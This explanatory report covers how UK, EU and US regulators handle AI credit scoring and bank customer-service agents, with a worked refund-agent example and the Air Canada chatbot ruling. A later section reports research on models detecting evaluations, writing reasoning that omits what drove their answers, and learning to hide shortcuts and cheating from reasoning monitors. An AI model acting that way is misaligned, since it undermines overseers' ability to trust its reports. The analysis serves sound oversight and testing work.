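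The Bank of England calls these principles "technology-agnostic and outcomes-focussed", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). They state an aim and leave the method to the bank. They are still process rules, since a supervisor can criticise a bank for skipping validation even if no model has failed. Britain therefore applies both approaches to the same credit score, whereas American regulators loosened both in 2026.

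SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements from their own models, so it does not cover a small bank or an online lender. It also deals mainly with the safety of the bank, so a validator who follows all five principles could still approve the model because the loans the bank did make are performing well.

### What the FCA found when it checked

The FCA has published several reviews of how firms apply the Duty. It read the first annual board reports of 180 firms. In July 2026 it published a review of how 38 firms design products (CMS, *FCA Review*) and another of how 56 firms monitor outcomes (Simmons & Simmons, *Consumer Duty*).

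The FCA's July review of monitoring is the most directly relevant to the scoring model. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), strong firms defined good outcomes for each product and each stage of the customer relationship, and acted when a measure crossed a threshold. Some also analysed rejected applications. Many other firms relied on indicators that change only after harm has happened, and could not explain why they had chosen their thresholds. Firms often documented their governance better than they showed it working in practice, and boards tended to read reports without challenging them.

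A badly chosen threshold could hide the fault. If the British bank investigates only when two groups' refusal rates differ by more than 25 percentage points, the 22-point gap never triggers an investigation, and every report to the board shows the measure as normal.

The strong firms analysed rejected applications to find out whether the people applying matched the people for whom they had designed the product. The same analysis would show the British bank that it was turning away many seasonal workers, but not whether they would have repaid.

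The figures of 180, 38 and 56 count firms, not customers, so they cannot show whether fewer people now get a bad loan or a wrong refusal than before July 2023. The staggered start might have allowed a proper test. For a year the Duty applied to products still on sale but not to closed ones, and the FCA could have compared fees and service between the two groups. But even that comparison could not have measured refusals, because closed products have no new applicants.

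### The argument over AI-specific rules

The FCA has declined to write separate rules for AI. It prefers to rely on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally answerable for parts of a firm's business. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee was concerned that regulators were not "doing enough", HFW reports, and said that waiting to see what happened exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA for practical guidance, by the end of 2026, on how the consumer protection and accountability rules apply to AI, but did not ask for an AI act.

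The regulators replied in April. The Bank of England rejected the phrase "wait and see" and pointed to its model-risk principles, which it planned to build on in 2026. The FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how existing rules cover AI and to a testing service that gives firms data and computing power. Neither reply quite addresses the committee's complaint that firms could not tell what the general rules required of an AI system. Even with rules in force, a bank may have little idea whether a gap of 22 points is acceptable.

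In July the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a review by one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Its seven recommendations include better oversight across the whole system and the use of AI agents in the FCA's own supervision. The review drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and found that one in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them.

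According to *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026), Mills considered the current framework a credible foundation but concluded that supervision cannot remain firm by firm as companies come to depend on the same AI. He also warned that the framework may come under increasing strain as AI acts more autonomously, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will stay unchanged, although the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous systems.

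The FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision and from firms that tested AI with the regulator. The guidance is meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins. It also warns of overreliance on AI suppliers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*), which matters for the British bank because it did not build its own model. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for AI agents.

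Some technology companies think the Duty itself goes too far. *Response to Call for Input*, from CCIA, a trade association whose members develop AI, calls outcome-based frameworks like the Duty "necessarily burdensome" and warns that they can slow investment that would benefit consumers. It also argues that a new service's problems may rise at first and then fall as firms and users learn, so an early increase is not always a reason to intervene. This may be fair for a new fraud filter, where the firm hears from blocked customers and can adjust, but the bank gets no such feedback from the applicants it refuses. CCIA also says that such frameworks should respond to risks in particular sectors, and consumer credit is one of the sectors where they are easiest to defend on that ground.

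### Does human review help?

Under the AI Act, the Irish bank must design its system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must understand its limits, be able to override it, and be aware of the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, questioned how much this achieves. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the machine's decisions (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Risk.net).

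The example supports their doubts. Reviewing all 2,000 refusals at ten minutes each would take the Irish bank's staff about 333 hours a year. The reviewers would see the same file the model used, including the missing deposits, and if they shared the developers' assumption that a missing deposit means a lost job, they would confirm the refusals. If they overturned 100 refusals more or less at random, they would correct only about ten wrong ones. Rite Aid also used human review. Its employees looked at both pictures before approaching a shopper, and still acted on many false matches.

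A reviewer also sees one applicant at a time, but the fault is visible only in the totals. An accountable executive with a table of refusal rates by group could quickly spot what reviewers might miss. If nobody has to produce that table, she can truthfully say that she had no warning. Accountability therefore depends on monitoring, just as human review depends on good evidence.

Human review works better when the reviewer gets new information, such as a seasonal worker's contract for next summer. Overturning a refusal also produces a repayment record, as a loan officer's override does. The bank could get both benefits without having a person approve every decision, by offering a review on request and checking a random sample of refusals. CCIA, an industry group, similarly accepts human involvement in some high-risk uses but argues that constant requests for approval tire people and make their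 attention less valuable where it is needed.

### Finding the 2 per cent

Both banks receive about 75 applications a month from people with irregular pay, and the model refuses about 30 of them. At the 18 per cent rate for everyone else, they would expect 13 or 14 refusals, and chance would rarely take the number outside 7 to 20. A bank that splits its refusals by pay pattern would see the gap after one month, when it had wrongly refused about 17 people. If it watched only the overall refusal rate, it would see 20 per cent instead of 18, which it could easily attribute to a change in who applied.

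The bank can use the gap to decide where to look for an error, but repayment records take much longer to confirm it. In the first six months the bank lends to 270 irregular earners. If the model predicts that 10 per cent will default within a year, the bank should expect about 27 defaults, with a normal range of 17 to 37. If the true rate is 4 per cent, about 11 will default, well below that range. But the bank would not have the full year's results on all those loans until 18 months after launch. The developers could have found the error before launch by testing the model separately on past loans to irregular earners.

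| | EU AI Act | UK Consumer Duty | SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good chance to find the error | Before launch, in the data and accuracy checks | About a month after launch, in refusal rates by group | Before launch, in validation |
| If the bank never separates irregular earners | It may declare good overall accuracy and never find the error | The yearly report may arrive after 200 wrong refusals and still not mention them | Accepted loans perform well, so the model passes |
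| Who can demand the evidence | The national financial supervisor | The FCA | The PRA |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since August 2024, but the high-risk duties apply to credit scoring only from December 2027, and existing models may stay exempt | In force for all lenders the FCA regulates | In force for banks that use their own capital models |

In principle, a bank would find the error earliest under the AI Act, which requires it to examine its data before anyone applies for credit. But the British bank is more likely to find it soon, because the Consumer Duty already applies to the model it is using. Neither regime requires banks to compare people by how regularly they are paid. The AI Act is more likely to prompt that comparison at first, because the bank must document who the model will affect and whether the data represent them. The Consumer Duty is more likely to prompt it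 again later, when the result has changed, for example because the bank has begun lending in a seaside town.

The FCA could find problems faster by asking every large lender for refusal rates for the same few customer groups and comparing them. A bank that refused 40 per cent of irregular earners would stand out if others refused 18 per cent. But if most lenders had bought the same score, those lenders would all refuse about 40 per cent and their rates would look normal. A seasonal worker wrongly turned down by one of them would be turned down by the others too.

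## General-purpose AI in customer decisions: Air Canada's chatbot and the banks' agents

The credit score that excluded seasonal workers was used for one kind of decision, so a supervisor could count the refusals and compare them. A system built on a large language model may explain a fee, refuse a refund and open a complaint in a single conversation. Courts and bank supervisors have only begun to deal with such systems. The best-known ruling concerns a claim for less than a thousand dollars and a chatbot that was probably of an older kind.

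### What Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply's link on the words "bereavement fares" led to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week of the first purchase, but the airline would not refund the difference. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

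Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to the tribunal that handles small claims in British Columbia. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
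5. The customer lost money as a result.

The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

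Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not need any. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and the airline's web page showed that it was wrong. Rivers inferred a lack of care from this contradiction and from the airline's failure to justify it. If the airline had produced records of careful testing, it could have disputed the third element, and Rivers would then have had to consider how it had built and checked the system. Hello Digit, which faced a deception charge, could not have made this argument.

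The customer used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was probably not a large language model like those companies use now. The tribunal's reasoning applies to both kinds of chatbot because it depends only on what the customer read. Lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier decisions on pre-programmed tools. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar disputes to follow.

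Rivers's handling of missing evidence may prove more useful than his remark about separate legal entities. Moffatt said an employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. The airline made only a general denial and did not say what the fare was, although it was in the best position to know. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, assuming the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could do the same when a company cannot produce the record of a customer's conversation.

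The award was about 1.25 times Moffatt's loss. Under the deterrence condition set out earlier, awards of that size match the total harm only if four out of five misled customers claim and win. Most would probably give up long before winning. Moffatt spent three months emailing the airline, and the decision came 15 months after the flight.

Some chatbot errors never reach a tribunal. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a code editor, told users that company policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and the company apologised after users complained publicly. They could spot the error because they had been using several devices without trouble. A new customer told of an invented rule might have obeyed it.

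### Validating a bank's agent

Suppose a bank buys access to a language model, writes instructions for it and connects it to customers' accounts. The result is an agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions. This one can refund fees of up to $50 and handles a million conversations a year.

The bank's policy is to refund a customer's first late-payment fee, $30, on request. In one year 40,000 customers ask. The agent refuses 10,000 of them, and 2,000 of those refusals are wrong, mostly because the customers did not use the word "refund" and the agent treated their requests as complaints. Those 2,000 customers lose $60,000, which the bank keeps. The bank gains from this error, whereas the lender that misread irregular pay lost the profit on 300 good borrowers.

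The bank asks a validator to review the agent, using the steps in the model-risk guidance that American regulators published in April 2026. She has trouble with the first definition because the Federal Reserve describes a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", and the agent's main output is text. The language model does calculate probabilities, but they are for the next piece of text, not for an outcome the bank can later observe, such as a default.

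The guidance recommends starting with a clear statement of purpose, because the purpose determines which data and tests are suitable. A credit score has one purpose, but customers can use the agent for any purpose they think of. Someone who asks about a late fee may go on to mention a lost job, a divorce or a suspected fraud, and each calls for a different response. The validator can list the few actions the agent may take, but not the situations in which it may take them.

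The next step, conceptual soundness, requires her to examine the model's design and the data behind it, but the developer holds the weights and training data. The guidance says that a bank should still develop an understanding of a bought-in model's design, development data and performance. That works for a credit score if the vendor is willing to describe its sample of borrowers. With a language model trained on an enormous collection of text, she could not tell from even a full description whether the agent will understand a customer who writes "you took $30 off me". She could test that phrase directly, but she would have to think of it first.

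Her results may also be out of date before she finishes. The developer may replace the model with a new version, and the bank's staff will keep editing the instructions. Either change can unintentionally alter how the agent handles fees. If a full review takes six weeks and the system changes materially every two months, she would be reviewing most of the time, and customers would be using an unreviewed version during each review.

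A single version of an agent can also answer the same question differently at different times. If it handles a request correctly 95 per cent of the time, its chance of doing so eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. A test that tries each request only once would pass the agent on most requests and detect little of this inconsistency.

Outcomes analysis is the hardest part of validation. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the defaults that follow, but no later event shows that a refund was wrongly refused. The customer pays the $30 and the account carries on as before. The validator can only have someone who knows the policy read the conversation and judge whether the refusal was right. This provides a second opinion rather than an observed outcome, although two competent readers would nearly always agree on a rule as simple as this one. They would agree less often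 about whether the agent had been fair to a customer in financial difficulty.

Testing for rare, serious errors is harder still. If she runs *n* test conversations and sees no serious error, the highest error rate *p* that remains plausible at the 95 per cent level satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 test conversations produce no serious errors, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 of them in a million real conversations. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones.

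In its guidance, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting a model's use and monitoring it more closely when a bank urgently needs it before validation is complete. An agent that keeps changing is, in effect, never fully validated, so capping refunds and closely monitoring live conversations may protect customers better than a long report written before launch.

### Why the agencies left agents out of the guidance

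The April 2026 guidance does not apply to this agent. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

The validator's difficulties are a good reason not to apply the old steps to agents unchanged, but a weaker reason for offering no guidance on them. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies could have revised it as the technology changed. Several of its ideas, such as independent challenge and keeping an inventory, do not depend on how a model works. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complains that bankers now have to settle most questions about agents themselves. It cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew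 by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, though the number in 2021 must have been very small.

The exclusion also creates an odd boundary. The guidance covers a bank that scores applicants with boosted trees, but not one that gives the same applications to a language model and asks for a decision, even though the language model is harder to check. The boundary matters less now that banks no longer face criticism for ignoring the guidance.

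The exclusion does not remove any legal duty. A bank whose language model refuses a loan must still give accurate reasons, and the ban on deceptive conduct applies to an agent's statements as it did to Hello Digit's. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies held back because the technology was changing too fast for definitive guidance, and that banks must still address its risks. Quartz (2026) reported in June that examiners were extending their existing tools for model risk, outside vendors and consumer protection to AI. Examiners were asking whether AI tools used information without authorization, and whether a bank could disentangle itself from a vendor whose system had been compromised.

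In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. By early December there was no sign that the agencies had issued it.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC acted alone on 4 November, issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a supervisory framework for its examiners. According to a footnote, the term covers the technologies that the government previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", rather than AI that surpasses human beings, the usual meaning of "superintelligence". The OCC took the term from Executive Order 14434, published in the Federal Register on 2 October 2026. The older statutory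 definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so an ordinary credit-scoring model also counts as Super Intelligence. Examiners cannot inspect a technology's promise, so in practice a reader can replace the term with "AI" throughout.

The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. Its main idea is that a bank can grade risk by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The examples below apply this idea to systems a bank might run.

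| System | Technology | What it can do without a person | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that moves money between accounts at a set balance | Very simple | Start payments | High if the amounts are large |
| Model that drafts internal memos | Advanced | Nothing outside the bank | Low |
| Agent that refunds fees of up to $50 | Advanced | Pay or refuse small sums | Moderate: each mistake is small and reversible, but there may be thousands |
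| Agent that refuses loan applications | Advanced | Turn people away | High: the applicant may never learn of the mistake |

This approach avoids the main problem with validating a general-purpose model. An examiner can look up what an agent is permitted to do, such as refuse loans, without understanding the model behind it, and those permissions stay the same when the developer updates the model. Hello Digit's savings tool would have ranked high on this scale because it took money from people's accounts every day without asking.

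Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework's sixteen components, which fall into six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what an agent is for, what data it can reach, what it may do, and when a person must step in. Some principles of model risk management may help a bank review agents, but the bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its reviews to a system that changes often, gives varying answers or depends on an outside developer.

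The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene. Having an employee approve each of the refund agent's 10,000 refusals, at three minutes each, would take 500 hours a year, about a quarter of one employee's time. That is affordable, and would prevent most of the 2,000 errors if the employee knew the policy and read the conversations. Approving a million conversations would take 50,000 hours, and the bank would do better to have its staff serve those customers directly.

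Morrison Foerster's summary also lists the factors a bank may use to grade a system, including the impact on customers and whether a decision can be reversed. For consumers, this improves on the April guidance, which allowed a bank to rate a model as immaterial because the portfolio was small. The suggested internal reports include compensation paid to customers, which could draw a board's attention to an agent's mistakes.

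But the framework imposes no duties on banks. It contains no enforceable standards and typically describes what a bank "may" do. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). An examiner who finds that nobody has checked the agent's refusals can ask about it but cannot cite the framework as a rule the bank has broken.

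The examiner would also have to fit her concern into supervisory standards that the OCC and the FDIC introduced in August. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, those standards direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. The agent's wrong refusals are not a financial risk to the bank, because they bring in $60,000, and the missing check is a matter of process. So she could reasonably conclude that neither is worth a formal criticism, unless she treats the refusals as a breach of consumer law.

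State officials have been more active. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance all year.

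### Testing with matched applications

A regulator can test how a language model behaves even if it cannot understand how the model works internally. The simplest method is to send the model two applications that differ in one detail. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) did this with real American mortgage applications in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They varied the applicant's race and credit score and asked language models from three leading developers whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

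The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white one. The gaps were largest for applicants with low scores and for riskier loans. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about the models a bank would buy today, but the same test can be run on any model without access to its internals.

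Bowen and colleagues also found that telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This is encouraging for lenders, since the remedy costs nothing, but rather worrying for a regulator. If one added sentence can remove a disparity, a later edit made for another reason might bring it back. A test result therefore applies only to a particular model with particular instructions, and the bank would have to repeat the test whenever either changed.

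Because a model's answers vary, the tester also has to separate a real effect from chance. Suppose a regulator submits 1,000 applications twice, once with a permanent job and once with a seasonal contract on the same income. The model gives both versions the same answer in 920 cases and approves only one version in the other 80. If the contract made no difference, the model should reject the seasonal version in about 40 of those 80, with a standard deviation of √80 ÷ 2, or about 4.5. If it rejects the seasonal version in 65, that is more than five standard deviations above 40, too far to plausibly be chance.

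A set of applications is not enough to test an agent, because the agent has to ask questions, apply a policy and change a record. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service at an imaginary shop and airline. A second language model plays the customer. After the conversation, the software compares the company's database with what it should contain if the agent had followed the written policy, so nobody has to judge the conversation itself. The best agents at the time completed fewer than half the tasks, and they completed fewer than a quarter of the shop's tasks on all eight attempts. Newer models do far better. A bank could test its agent on its own refund policy in the same way, and would have found the agent's fault quickly if some of the simulated customers had complained without using the word "refund".

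Such tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) examined part of this assumption in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by asking models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92, on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. The study did not measure whether models behave better when they recognise a test. Still, their ability to recognise tests makes a good result weaker evidence of how they will treat real customers, especially if the test customers are tidier and more articulate than real ones.

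The earlier credit card experiment avoided this problem by using predictions for real applicants. A regulator can avoid it here too by reading finished conversations with real customers, because the agent cannot tell which ones she will choose.

### Asking the model for its reasons

When a lender refuses credit, the law requires its refusal letter to describe the factors it actually considered. A language model, unlike a credit score, can generate an explanation of its decision in fluent English. A lender may be tempted to put that explanation in the letter, but it has to be true as well as plausible.

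Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint at the answer, and selected the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. They then checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, so the written reasoning usually left out something that had determined the answer. If a missing pay deposit influenced a loan decision in the same way, the letter might cite debt instead without anyone having lied.

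Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had become much more honest. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) had reported a similar effect. When a model was penalised for stating an intention to cheat in its reasoning, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

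A rule that treats a model's explanation as evidence can make the explanation less informative. If a regulator fined lenders whenever a model's written reasoning mentioned an applicant's neighbourhood, developers would train the model until the mentions stopped, but the neighbourhood might still affect its decisions. For this reason, Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. To keep the reasoning informative, a regulator would similarly have to use it to find leads and base any penalty on the decisions themselves.

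A lender can find the real reasons more reliably by changing the application and running it again. It could restore the seasonal worker's two missing deposits, change nothing else, and see whether the model now approves the loan. Because the model's answers vary, the lender should run each version perhaps 20 times. If approvals rise from 2 in 20 to 17 in 20, the missing deposits were a principal reason for the denial, whatever explanation the model gave. Testing one input this way takes 40 runs, and comparing several takes more, but running a language model on a short file costs little compared with a loan officer's time.

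### Why judging results is also harder

Judging these systems by what happens to customers avoids the difficulties of inspecting them, but it can depend on customers being able to bring a claim. Moffatt's claim succeeded partly because Moffatt had kept the chatbot's written answer, a published policy contradicted it, and the loss was large enough to pursue. The claim would have been much harder if any of these had been missing.

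The refund agent's customers lack at least two of these. Few people save a chat about a $30 fee. The bank may not have published its policy, in which case a refused customer has nothing to compare the refusal with and will probably believe it. Unlike Hello Digit's users and Rite Aid's shoppers, she would not know that anything had gone wrong.

These systems handle so many conversations that a pattern of errors is hard to spot. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant, which also handled refunds, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. At the invented bank, one conversation in 500 ends with a wrongly refused refund. An official who read 2,000 conversations at random would expect to find four, scattered among questions about balances and lost cards, and might dismiss them as ordinary errors.

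The law is less of an obstacle than the evidence. The FTC has long held that a small injury to many people can be substantial, so $60,000 taken $30 at a time could count as unfair. If the agent told customers that the bank did not refund late fees, it also made a false statement about something that mattered to them, and the deception test fits as well as it did in Hello Digit's case.

Responsibility is less clear when one company builds the model and another uses it. Under the reasoning in Moffatt's case, the bank is responsible to the customer, which is sensible because the bank chose to let the agent refuse refunds and wrote the agent's instructions. But the fault may lie in how the model interprets indirect requests, which the bank cannot correct. The developer could correct it but never sees the bank's policy or the disputed fees. If 50 similar banks use the same model and each wrongly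 refuses 2,000 customers, the total harm is $3 million, but each bank's regulator sees only $60,000.

A court could make developers share the cost, and Colorado's new law requires courts to divide liability for discrimination according to fault. But the FTC dropped its order against Rytr, which suggests that federal officials are reluctant to hold developers of general tools responsible for what others do with them. The bank could seek compensation from the developer by contract, but a developer with many customers may refuse, as Rite Aid's first vendor did when it disclaimed responsibility for wrong matches. If neither the bank nor the developer pays for errors that customers never notice, they have no financial reason to look for them.

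### Logging conversations and reviewing a sample

Both approaches lack a reliable record of how the agent treated real customers. The bank can produce one by logging every conversation and action and having people review some of them. Parts of this already exist. The EU will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, Earnest must keep the data behind each credit decision, and the OCC's framework mentions documentation and live monitoring.

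How the bank chooses the sample matters more than the sample's size. A random 2,000 conversations out of a million would contain about four wrongly refused refunds. If the reviewers instead checked a random 500 of the 10,000 refusals, they should find about 100 errors, since one refusal in five is wrong. The count would usually fall between about 82 and 118, so they could estimate that 16 to 24 per cent of refusals were wrong, or 1,600 to 2,400 a year. At five minutes per refusal, the review would take about 42 hours.

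The bank can then use the log to search all 10,000 refusals for the pattern and repay everyone affected, including people who never complained, which a court case rarely achieves. It can also test the next version of the agent on the same conversations before releasing it, which partly addresses the problem of a model that keeps changing.

The method works because a reviewer can compare a refusal with a written policy. If the bank instead tells the agent to use its judgment about refunds, the reviewer can only look for inconsistency, for example by checking whether customers who write in imperfect English get fewer refunds for similar requests. Credit refusals are even harder to review, because the log will not show whether the applicant would have repaid.

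Sampling also misses rare disasters. If the agent drains one customer's account in every 200,000 conversations, a review of 500 will almost certainly not include such a case. Limits on what the agent can do, such as the $50 cap, protect customers better against such errors, and a customer whose account is drained will at least notice.

The bank has little reason to find errors in the sample because it gains from them, so a regulator could draw the sample herself from the bank's log and have her own staff read it. She could also borrow the inference that Rivers drew against Air Canada and presume that a refusal was wrong if the bank had not kept the conversation, so that the bank would be worse off losing a log than keeping one that showed its mistakes.

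Keeping every conversation also creates risks for customers. People tell a bank's chatbot about illness, debt and divorce, and thieves and the bank's own marketing department would both want a complete log. Morrison Foerster's summary lists data minimisation and deletion among the privacy points that a bank may consider, and both conflict with keeping a long record. A compromise would be to keep the full text for a few months, long enough to sample it, and afterwards only the request, the decision and the amount. A customer who found out two years later that she had been entitled to a refund could still prove that she had asked for one.
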